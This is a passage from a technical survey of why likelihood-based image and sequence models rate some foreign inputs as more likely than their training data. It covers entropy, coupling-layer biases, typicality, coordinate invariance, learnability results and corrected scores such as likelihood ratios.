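However, variance can be only part of the explanation. The formula applies only to the constant-volume version of Glow, and it ignores how pixels relate to each other. Shuffling a photograph's pixels leaves its contrast unchanged but turns it into noise, and a good image model would assign this noise a lower likelihood than the photograph.

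### Foreign images that are more predictable

Entropy covers both contrast and the relations between pixels. The entropy H[Q] of a distribution Q is the average of −log q(x) over its own data, and it measures how unpredictable those data are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the fact that log p(x) equals log q(x) minus log(q(x)/p(x)). Averaging over images from Q gives

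average log p(x) = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H[Q].

Here P is the fitted model. The KL divergence penalizes mismatch between the model and the data. The entropy depends only on the data, but it also lowers the score. Foreign data can therefore score well despite a large mismatch if they are predictable enough.

Suppose the training data follow N(0, 1) and the model fits them perfectly. The training data then have an average log-likelihood of −1.419 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Suppose the foreign data follow N(0, 0.01), which has the same mean and a tenth of the spread. Their mismatch with the model lowers their average log-likelihood by 1.808 nats, but their entropy of −0.884 nats raises it by 0.884, so the average is −1.808 + 0.884 = −0.924. This is 0.495 nats higher than the average for the training data. In an image of 3,072 independent values of this kind, the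 gap grows to about 1,520 nats.

A gap between average scores hurts a monitor less if individual scores vary widely. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem account for this variation with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean. For a random pair of one foreign and one in-distribution input, the foreign input has the higher likelihood with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the mean of the gap between their scores and σ² is its variance. In the Gaussian example, μ is 1,520 and σ² is about 1,536, so the foreign input has the higher likelihood in more than 99.9% of pairs, and a perfect model would get an AUROC below 0.001.

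Swapping the two distributions reverses the result. Under a model of N(0, 0.01), data from that distribution average a log-likelihood of 0.884 nats, and data from N(0, 1) average −48.6. The mismatch and the higher entropy of the wider data now both lower their average. This matches the one-way pattern among the image datasets if images of house numbers have lower entropy than images of animals and vehicles.

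Nobody knows the exact entropy of an image dataset, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not try to measure it, but Glow's scores allow a rough estimate. Average bits per dimension equal the data's entropy plus the KL penalty, so a model's average score can't be below the entropy. The Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 on SVHN, so the entropy is at most that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.389 on the same images, so its penalty is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. If both models come about equally close to the entropy of their own data, CIFAR-10 has about 1.407 bits per dimension more entropy than SVHN, which is more than four times the minimum penalty. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, the same calculation gives a penalty of at least 0.571 and an entropy difference of about 1.696.

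Kim and Yoon tested the effect of entropy by adding faint random noise to the SVHN images, which makes the images less predictable. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the AUROC rose towards 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is less than three of the 256 brightness steps, and the digits remain easy to read. They also cite work by Osada and colleagues in which replacing images with a single flat colour made the problem worse, so damage to the content does not explain the improvement.

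But the noise also makes each pixel harder to guess from its neighbours, so the experiment is equally good evidence for an explanation based on the network's design.

### What coupling layers learn

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied flows made of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for each remaining pixel x, which becomes (x + t) × exp(s). The log-likelihood rises with s, but a large s also magnifies x + t, and large values have low density under the final Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only if −t is close to x, which requires the layer to predict x from the unchanged pixels.

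If the typical prediction error for a pixel is r, the best scale is 1/r, and the pixel contributes −log r plus a constant to the log-likelihood. Halving the error therefore adds log 2, or one bit. In this simplified picture, the likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 means that the model predicts pixels in SVHN's house numbers about twice as accurately as those in the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on.

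In the usual design, visible and hidden pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Guessing that a pixel resembles its neighbours works for clothing, digits, faces and house numbers. It works best in large, even patches, which are common in simple images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small flow on FashionMNIST and found that its layers filled in the hidden pixels of MNIST digits just as well.

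Hiding half of the image at a time should make the hidden pixels hard to predict, since most of them then have no visible neighbours. The first layer did predict the bottom half badly, but later layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not infer the top of a digit from its bottom alone. The next layer could reconstruct the top because the first layer had encoded information about it in the bottom half.

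Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to block both shortcuts. They trained three flows of the same size that differed only in which pixels each layer hides:

- With the chessboard pattern, MNIST scored above FashionMNIST and SVHN above CelebA.
- With alternating halves, the foreign images still scored higher on average, but by less.
- With a cyclic pattern, in which information has to pass through three layers before it can return to the same part of the image, FashionMNIST overtook MNIST. CelebA came close to SVHN but stayed slightly below it.

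Narrowing the network inside each layer so that it could pass on only 10 or 50 numbers had much the same effect. It solved the problem for clothing and digits but not quite for faces and house numbers. The training data stayed the same, so their entropy cannot explain the changes.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) argue that most of an image's likelihood comes from edges, smooth areas and other small-scale features that all natural images share, so what the picture shows has little effect. They conclude that raw likelihoods detect foreign objects well only if training includes an extra term that lowers the likelihood of outliers. They also replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which look at small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. According to Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, this improved detection on the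 difficult dataset pairs, although the model fitted its own data worse.

Kirichenko and colleagues also ruled out the number of dimensions as the cause. They trained flows on the 1,792 learned features that an ImageNet classifier computes for each image, instead of on 3,072 colour values. House numbers now scored below CIFAR-10 on average, with an AUROC of 73%, and the flows trained on CelebA and SVHN features came close to 100%. Nearly halving the number of dimensions could hardly have done this alone, but the features also describe objects rather than the surfaces that pixels mostly describe.

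### Is the model simply wrong?

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute the idea that even a perfect model would fail. They would not expect to find a house number among images drawn from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, however many were drawn. If they are right, the true density of house numbers under that distribution is zero, and a model that gives them any density is wrong. They admit that this assumption cannot be tested.

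Such a huge error could survive training because it can have very little effect on the average log-likelihood, as Zhang and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and ten thousand foreign ones with a true probability of zero. A model moves 1% of its probability from the familiar images to the foreign ones, spread evenly. Each familiar image now has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each foreign image has one in a million, so the model rates the foreign images as more likely. But the average log-likelihood of the familiar images has fallen by only 0.01 nats, and 99 of every 100 images that the model generates are still familiar. If there were only a hundred foreign images, giving each the same one-in-a-million probability would lower the average by 0.0001 nats.

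Real cases can be far more extreme. The total probability of a group of images is roughly their density times the volume they occupy, and entropy measures the logarithm of that volume. Based on the figures for Glow above, all house numbers together would hold about 2 to the power −1,020 of the CIFAR-10 model's probability, or 10 to the power −307. The model would never generate one, although it assigns each of them a far higher density than its own training images. Removing this probability would improve the fit to CIFAR-10 by an amount too small to measure, so training on CIFAR-10 alone does not favor removing it.

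Kirichenko and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. For any model with a bounded density and any finite set of foreign images, there is another model that gives every training image exactly the same density and the foreign images a density as high as one likes. Both models score equally well on the training objective, so the network's design and the way it learns, which researchers call its inductive biases, determine which one training produces.

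The same networks can learn to rate foreign images as less likely than their own. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, the autoregressive model described earlier, to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST. Over five runs, the average AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of new FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Kirichenko and colleagues had obtained the same kind of separation with a flow. However, both experiments used the foreign images in training, so they show that the networks are flexible enough to separate the datasets, but not that a network could learn to do so without knowing what to reject. A model that has learned to reject digits may also still accept other kinds of foreign images.

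### Which explanations conflict?

Most of these explanations are compatible. The variance explanation is close to a special case of the entropy explanation, because the entropy of a Gaussian rises with the logarithm of its variance. Flows assign high likelihood to low-entropy images by predicting pixels from their neighbours. If there is an estimation error, the inductive biases explain why it favours smooth images rather than, for example, random noise.

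The entropy identity follows from the definitions for any pair of distributions with densities, so the disagreement is about what a perfect model would do. In the Gaussian example, the two distributions overlap, the KL penalty is finite and a perfect model fails. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 has an infinite KL penalty on SVHN, and low likelihood identifies foreign images perfectly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that real models give SVHN images finite likelihoods, which suggests that poor fit may be part of the problem.

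No experiment can settle this directly, because nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues instead used a trained Glow model as the true distribution. They drew 40,000 images from it and briefly trained a second, smaller Glow on them. The second model fitted worse, with 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples against 3.45 for the original, but it was slightly better at detecting CelebA images as foreign, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. So a more accurate density need not make a better detector when distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible for real photographs and treat it as evidence that the distributions don't overlap. One could just as well accept it and conclude that likelihood is the wrong score.

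For the models in use today, the evidence favours an explanation that combines entropy with the KL penalty. Low entropy raises the likelihood of simple images, which explains why the failure occurs in one direction. Whether it raises their likelihood above that of the model's own images depends on the KL penalty, which changes with the architecture. That is why the cyclic pattern could reverse the order of clothing and digits without any change in the data.

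### The images that models rate highest

The evidence so far compares a handful of datasets, but some other images get even higher likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives a plain mid-grey square a score of 0.589 bits per dimension, far better than any of the datasets, while random pixels score 15.773.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) examined this question in diffusion models. Their sampler removes noise as usual down to a chosen level, then switches to a deterministic path meant to reach the clean image with the highest density among those compatible with the noisy one. The path reaches that image only if the data are Gaussian, so for photographs it finds images with very high density, but not necessarily the highest. On CIFAR-10, they compared its results with 512 ordinary samples at each noise level,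 and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

They repeated the search with models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs. Switching at a high noise level produced nearly blank images. Switching at a medium level produced images that look like cartoons, with flat colours and clean outlines, although the training data contain no cartoons. Switching late produced blurred photographs. All of these had higher likelihoods than realistic samples.

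Next they blurred 192 test photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across the originals and the blurred copies, images with less information, measured by file size after PNG compression, tended to have higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. Blurred copies make up six-sevenths of those images, so the correlation partly reflects the blurring itself and could be lower among unblurred photographs.

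Diffusion models have no coupling layers, so the way those layers fill in hidden pixels can't be the whole cause. A tendency to assign higher likelihoods to predictable images is consistent with the results for both flows and diffusion models. The blurred faces also show that the problem isn't limited to foreign subjects. A monitor that flags low likelihoods would rate an out-of-focus camera frame as more normal than a sharp one, even though a classifier may do much worse on the blurred frame.

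Karczewski and colleagues could examine only trained models, so it is still unknown whether the true distribution of faces also has its highest density at blank or blurred images. They did show that an ordinary sampler almost never returns such images.

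## When is low density the right test?

A monitor with a perfect model of the training distribution could still be a poor detector, because the density of ID inputs is only half of what the task requires. Let p(x) be the true density of ID inputs and q(x) the true density of OOD inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, identifies the best possible score as the ratio

r(x) = q(x) / p(x).

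At any false-alarm rate, thresholding this ratio detects at least as many OOD inputs as thresholding any other score, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

False alarms work like a budget. Flagging a group of inputs costs false alarms in proportion to the group's share of ID inputs, and catches OOD inputs in proportion to its share of those. The monitor gets the most for its budget by flagging the groups with the highest ratio first. Consider four kinds of input:

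| Kind | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0.1 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| C | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| D | 5% | 20% | 4 |

If the operator tolerates false alarms on 35% of ID inputs, the ratio score flags D and B and catches 80% of OOD inputs. A monitor that scores inputs by how rare they are among ID inputs flags D, C and half of B, and catches 65% of OOD inputs.

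The best ranking does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, Järve and colleagues write the probability that x is one of them as

1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α r(x))),

which rises with r(x) for every α. A larger α justifies a lower threshold on the ratio but leaves the order of the inputs as it was.

### Foreign inputs that could be anywhere

A density monitor scores inputs by −log p(x), without using q. This score gives the best possible ranking exactly when the ratio r(x) is a strictly decreasing function of p(x). Inputs with equal density under the ID distribution must then also have equal density under the OOD distribution.

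In the simplest case the OOD inputs are uniform, so q is a constant c and the ratio is c / p(x). Bishop's 1994 proposal rests on this case. Within the region that the novel inputs cover, the rule with the fewest errors is to raise an alarm when

p(x) < α c / (1 − α).

This supplies the threshold that a density lacks on its own. If the adult heights have a mean of 1.70 metres and a standard deviation of 0.10, and 1% of the records are typing errors distributed uniformly between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, then c is 0.5 per metre and the threshold is 0.00505 per metre. The monitor therefore flags heights below 1.33 or above 2.07 metres. Järve and colleagues extend the result to every threshold. When OOD inputs are uniform, no score has a higher AUROC than the ID density.

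Uniformity is a strange assumption for images. An image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values almost always looks like television static, because each value is random and independent of its neighbours. Image models already give such noise a very low likelihood, but the out-of-distribution images that are hard to detect, such as house numbers, look nothing like noise.

A uniform OOD distribution is sufficient for low density to be the best test, but not necessary. Suppose that ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(0, 4), which has twice the spread. The ratio is ½ exp(3x²/8), which grows with distance from zero while p shrinks, so low density is again the best test. If the OOD distribution is instead narrower than the ID distribution, the ratio is highest where p is highest. The best monitor in the earlier Gaussian example, where the OOD distribution had a tenth of the spread,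 would therefore flag inputs with unusually high density.

### Foreign inputs on one side

Li and colleagues use an even simpler pair of distributions, N(0, 1) for ID inputs and N(2, 1) for OOD inputs. The ratio of OOD to ID density is exp(2x − 2), which always increases with x, whereas the ID density falls as x moves away from zero in either direction.

| Score | Alarm at 5% false alarms | OOD inputs caught | AUROC |
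|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ID density | x below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 51.6% | 0.855 |
| Density ratio | x above 1.64 | 63.9% | 0.921 |

The AUROC of the ratio is the probability that a random OOD value is larger than a random ID value. The OOD value minus the ID value is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The AUROC of the density is the probability that the OOD value is farther from zero, which is Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² = 0.855. The density's AUROC is lower because −2 and 2 get the same density score, even though an input of 2 is about seven times as dense among OOD inputs as among ID inputs and an input of −2 is only about 1/400 as dense.

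A model that fits the ID data worse can do better here. Li and colleagues consider models of the form N(μ, 1), where μ = 0 fits the ID data perfectly but the AUROC is highest as μ goes to minus infinity. Even μ = −1 raises the AUROC to 0.919, although it lowers the average log-likelihood of ID data by 0.5 nats. A model centred far to the left ranks inputs almost exactly by how far right they are, as the ratio does. Zhang and colleagues show how to construct such models in general by dividing p by q and, if the integral is finite, rescaling the result so that it integrates to one. The new density misdescribes the ID data but ranks inputs optimally for that q.

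Density does better when we don't know which side the foreign inputs will lie on. If they are equally likely to come from N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1), the ratio is ½ e⁻² (e²ˣ + e⁻²ˣ), which increases as x moves away from zero in either direction. Low density is therefore the best test, and its AUROC of 0.855 is the highest any score can reach.

### The choice of coordinates

A change of coordinates can change p(x) but not the ratio r(x), so an OOD distribution can meet the condition in one set of coordinates and violate it in another. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base a general argument against density scores on this fact. They regard an image file as one arbitrary record of a scene, shaped by the camera, the sensor and the file format. If an invertible function converts one record into another, both contain the same information, so a monitor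 with unlimited data should give the same result for both.

Density scores violate this principle, because a change of coordinates brings in the same correction for stretching as in a normalizing flow. For a single coordinate x and a new coordinate y = f(x),

p_Y(y) = p(x) / |dy/dx|.

Let p(x) = 2x for x between 0 and 1. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 0.3, so 0.3 looks more foreign. Now record y = x⁴ instead. The slope is 4x³, so the new density is 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²). That makes 0.62 for the first input and 5.56 for the second, and 0.9 looks more foreign. An intermediate choice, y = x², gives every input the same density:

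| Coordinate | Density of x = 0.3 | Density of x = 0.9 | Inputs flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | 1.8 | x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | No ranking |
| x⁴ | 5.56 | 0.62 | x above 0.97 |

All three monitors have a perfect density model of the same data.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce practically any such reversal. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, stretching one coordinate locally by a factor of the original density p divided by the score makes the new density equal to the score at every point. In two or more dimensions, reversals remain possible even if the new coordinates must follow a familiar distribution, such as the Gaussian that a normalizing flow aims for, because a suitable twist of the space can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

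Those transformations are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely tamper with inputs this way. They also offer a plainer example, a set of coloured pixels in which nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white ones. But the shades of black fill 1,000 times as much of the colour space as white does, so both have a density of about 0.001, and a density monitor flags only the grey, at 0.0001. The example is a little unfair, since the grey pixels are the rarest. Still, the monitor scores white as no more unusual than the shades of black that make up nearly all the pixels.

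Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can give density to a point that had none. If house numbers have zero density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10, they rank last in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset would make its density positive everywhere. This is correct but proves little, because with very faint noise the density at a clearly different image would be extremely small, and only an extreme change of coordinates could raise it above that of familiar images.

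### Can one always find suitable coordinates?

The choice of coordinates could also help density scores. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation always makes the OOD data uniform, which would make low density the best test, but they leave the question to future work. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, which Le Lan and Dinh describe for another purpose, largely answers it. This rearrangement replaces each coordinate with its rank, between 0 and 1, among inputs that share the same earlier coordinates. It turns any distribution with positive density on a convex region into a uniform one. If the ID data lie within the region that the OOD data cover, the rearrangement based on the OOD distribution makes the OOD data uniform and low density the best test.

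Building the rearrangement requires knowing q. In one dimension, the new coordinate is the share of OOD inputs below x. Its slope is q(x), so the ID density in the new coordinate is p(x) / q(x), the inverse of the ratio. Anyone who can find this coordinate can already compute the ratio directly. If ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1), the new density is exp(2 − 2x), and flagging inputs where it is low gives the optimal AUROC of 0.921. If the OOD inputs follow N(−2, 1) instead, the same coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.079. So a suitable space may exist for each OOD distribution, but it can't be found from the ID data alone.

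### What survives a change of coordinates

Density ratios stay the same when the coordinates change. In the example with p(x) = 2x, suppose the reference distribution is uniform in x, with a density of 1 everywhere. The ratio of the data density to the reference density is 0.6 at x = 0.3 and 1.8 at x = 0.9. In the coordinate x⁴, the reference densities at these inputs become 9.26 and 0.34, but the ratios are still 0.6 and 1.8. A plain density is equivalent to a ratio whose reference is uniform in the coordinates the data happen to use. Le Lan and Dinh prefer that designers state the reference explicitly, although this requires guessing how anomalies are distributed.

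Region probabilities also stay the same under a change of coordinates, just as the share of people in a height interval stayed the same when heights were converted to centimetres, but someone still has to choose the regions.

Discrete data, including stored images, do not have this problem because each possible value has its own probability. Saving an image in another lossless format does not change how often it occurs. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the transformations above have no direct counterpart for discrete data, but add that someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same value. Li and colleagues show the effect of this choice with a training set of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half of the animals are dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. A model of breeds therefore assigns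 every dog a probability 100 times lower than every cat's, while a model of species assigns them equal probabilities. The species model is the better choice for a monitor meant to detect other animals.

The optimality condition still applies to discrete data. Low probability is the best test if, for example, all possible values are equally common among OOD inputs, which for stored images again means that the OOD inputs look like static.

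### The typical set

High-dimensional distributions can also have their highest density where samples almost never fall, which some researchers have used to explain why image models assign such high density to foreign images. For example, a small colour image has 3,072 coordinates. If a Gaussian has that many independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density is highest at the origin, but 99.7% of its samples lie at a distance of between 53.3 and 57.5, close to √3,072 = 55.4. The density falls with distance, but the volume available at distance s grows in proportion to s³⁰⁷¹, and the two effects balance at about 55.4.

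The log-density is −2,823 nats at the origin and about −4,359 nats at a typical sample, so the density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high at the origin. A monitor that flags low density would therefore rate the origin as the most normal input possible.

Information theory has a name for the region where samples do fall. The typical set of a distribution with entropy H contains the sequences of N independent draws that satisfy

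|H + (1/N) Σₙ log p(xₙ)| ≤ ε,

where ε sets the tolerance. For a single input, the condition is that −log p(x) must be close to H. In the Gaussian example H is 4,359 nats, and 95% of samples fall within 77 nats of it. The origin misses by 1,536 nats and would set off an alarm. Nalisnick and colleagues later built a score on this idea.

The typical-set hypothesis applies the same reasoning to photographs. Images of house numbers may truly have a high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10, but lie in a region with so little total probability that one would never draw them. On this view, the models estimate the density correctly, but the low-density test fails.

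Zhang and colleagues reject this hypothesis because it requires the two distributions to overlap, and then no monitor can separate them perfectly. They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose each input has 100 yes-or-no values, each "yes" with probability 0.75. The all-yes input is the most probable, at 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, but it is not typical, because typical inputs have about 75 yeses. Each input with exactly 75 yeses has a probability of only 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵, but there are about 2.4 × 10²³ of them. Replacing one of these in the typical set with the all-yes input gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high total probability cannot be the reason for excluding the all-yes input.

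The smallest set with a given total probability consists of the inputs with the highest density, which are the ones an ordinary density monitor accepts. The typical set is distinctive only because its members have nearly equal densities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason for a monitor to rely on that property. There could be a reason if foreign inputs include both noisy images with very low density and simple images with very high density, because the ratio would then be high at both extremes. But this is again an assumption about q.

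Typicality also depends on what one measures. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, a distance of 0 from the origin is extremely atypical, but Li and colleagues point out that the average of the origin's coordinates, also 0, is typical. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is 55.4 from the origin and has exactly average log-density, so it belongs to the typical set. But the average of its coordinates is 1, about 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. As an image, it would be a featureless square.

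Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. In coordinates where the data are uniform, every input has the same log-density, so every input is typical. Even the surprising position of the Gaussian's peak depends on the coordinates. If we describe each point by its distance from the origin and a set of angles, the density along any fixed direction is highest at a distance of about 55.4, where the samples are, and falls to zero towards the origin.

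### Do the densities of real images concentrate?

The Gaussian example depends on nearly all samples having almost the same log-density: 95% of them fall within 77 nats of the mean, which is less than 2% of the entropy. If the log-densities of photographs vary much more than this, a typicality test has to accept a much wider range.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained an energy-based model on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its outputs are normalised log-probabilities. One part of the training objective fixes how the energy changes from one image to a slightly different one, as in a diffusion model, and another part fixes how it changes as noise increases. Two networks trained on separate subsets of the photographs gave nearly identical log-probabilities, so the values are unlikely to reflect memorised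 training images.

Guth and colleagues found that the probability of an image varies substantially with its content, contrary to the usual assumption of concentration. Their two networks gave similar estimates, but both could be wrong in the same way because the networks share a design. If the finding holds, the Gaussian shell is a poor model of natural images, and a simple image with a high density might be an ordinary member of the distribution.

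### No score works against every foreign distribution

All of these tests depend on some assumption about OOD inputs, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. For any score that can give different inputs the same value, there is an OOD distribution that the score separates from the ID distribution no better than chance. This is true even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the ID distribution.

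The proof constructs Q by moving probability among inputs with equal scores. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not that of the scores. The monitor then flags the same share of inputs from Q as from P at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian, whose density depends only on distance from the origin. To draw from Q, they sample a point from the Gaussian and flip the sign of its second coordinate if the two coordinates have opposite signs. All the points then lie in two opposite quadrants. The difference is obvious in a scatter plot, but every point is as far from the origin as before, so neither a density monitor nor a typicality test, which uses the same log-density, can detect it.

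The theorem still allows Q to be detected. A score that checks whether the two coordinates have the same sign reaches an AUROC of 0.75, the best possible here, because half of the ID points pass the same check. But that score is useless against distributions such as a wider Gaussian that fills all four quadrants equally. The theorem also applies only to monitors that score one input at a time. Given a large batch from Q, a monitor could detect the empty quadrants.

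### What a monitor can learn from ID data alone

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) develops a related theory of how much training data would help. It starts with a set of candidate scores and a set of possible situations, each pairing an ID distribution with an OOD distribution. An algorithm sees n ID examples and picks a score. The task is learnable if some algorithm's average AUROC is within ε(n) of the best candidate's in every situation, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. A parallel definition uses the average loss of a classifier that must label ID inputs and reject OOD ones.

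If every pair of ID and OOD distributions is possible, OOD detection is unlearnable as soon as two candidate scores rank two inputs differently. Suppose, as in the earlier bell curves, that the ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and the OOD inputs follow either N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1). The best score for each case reaches an AUROC of 0.921, but no single score averages more than 0.855 over the two. Collecting more ID examples cannot close this gap, because they follow the same distribution in both cases.

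Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, the task can be unlearnable if the candidate classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees success. For fully connected networks, the task without overlap is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Small colour images meet this condition, with about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. But with a single ID class and a finite set of inputs, learnability requires the candidates to include practically every way of dividing the inputs into ID and OOD, which is far more than any real network can represent.

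The positive results assume restrictions on the OOD data. When only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, Fang and colleagues find the classification version learnable exactly when one classifier can be nearly optimal on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. The excess error then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. They also study a case, similar to a relaxed form of Bishop's assumption, where an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between 1/b and b throughout the relevant region. Wherever there are no ID inputs, the OOD density must then lie between 2/b and 2b, so the OOD data cannot be concentrated in a few small spots.

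Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the ID data in both subject and style, but that nobody should expect an algorithm to work universally. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard than uniform learnability that allows the amount of data required to differ from case to case. The weaker standard is less reassuring in practice, because an engineer who does not know what the OOD inputs will look like may be unable to tell how much data is enough.

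## Can the likelihood score be corrected?

Since 2018, researchers have proposed many ways to correct the score from a trained density model without replacing the model. The simplest methods subtract a reference value from the log-likelihood. Others flag any unusual value, not only low ones, or add information about the model and its computations.

The early papers mostly tested models trained on CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST, where the raw score fails worst. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, later compared several corrections in both directions, using flow-matching models and images of 32 × 32 pixels. The table gives AUROC, with the training data named first in each column:

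| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | SVHN / CelebA | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.728 | 0.179 |
| Minus compressed size | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Density of states | 0.802 | 0.432 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.717 | 0.776 |
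| Ensemble variance | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.609 | 0.449 |
| Noise-space test | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.986 |

The researchers who developed the method in the last row also ran the older ones, so an independent comparison might be less favorable to it. Every correction helps in the first column, but each of the older ones falls below 0.5 on at least one pair, and some make results worse where the raw likelihood already worked.

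### Subtracting a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an autoregressive model on DNA sequences from known bacteria and used its likelihood to flag sequences from bacteria discovered later. The AUROC was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters in a sequence that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. A sequence from a new bacterium could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content alone.

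Their correction assumes that each input mixes background values, which follow such general statistics, with semantic values that are specific to the training data, and that the two parts are independent. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is a background model and a low value marks a foreign input. To train p₀, Ren and colleagues replace some of the letters or pixel values in the training data with random others, usually 10% to 20% of them, and fit a second model of the same design. The replacements destroy specific patterns but should leave the general statistics largely intact.

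A made-up example shows the cancellation. The foreign image has an easy background, so its total log-likelihood is higher, but the main model predicts its semantic values worse than the background model does:

| Image | Background (both models) | Semantic (main model) | Semantic | log p(x) | LLR(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −90 | −20 | −30 | −110 | 10 |
| Foreign | −45 | −40 | −30 | −85 | −10 |

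This works only if both models describe the background equally well in familiar and foreign inputs. The method also needs a good replacement rate, which Ren and colleagues chose using OOD examples. To distinguish clothing from handwritten digits, they tuned the rate on NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same format as the digits. For the bacteria, they tuned it on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on later ones. They report that simulated OOD data can be used instead, but an engineer who tunes on letters is already assuming a good deal about what the OOD inputs will look like.

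The score did not transfer well to other models. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit applied it to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.265 on house numbers (SVHN), against 0.193 for the raw likelihood. They suspect that VAE likelihoods are too close together. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 0.49 bits per dimension in their VAE and 1.40 in their Glow. In Kim and Yoon's comparison of residual flows, a likelihood-ratio score reached an AUROC of 0.851 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. When the training data were digits and the foreign set was clothing, it reached only 0.087, compared with 0.979 for the raw likelihood.

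### Subtracting the compressed file size

A general-purpose compressor such as PNG can stand in for the background model. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) first measured how closely likelihood follows complexity, estimated by compressed file size. Across twelve datasets, the correlation between size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST, whichever compressor they used. The datasets included plain-coloured squares and pure noise, and such extremes strengthen a correlation. However, Bomatter and colleagues found a strong relation within the CIFAR-10 test images alone.

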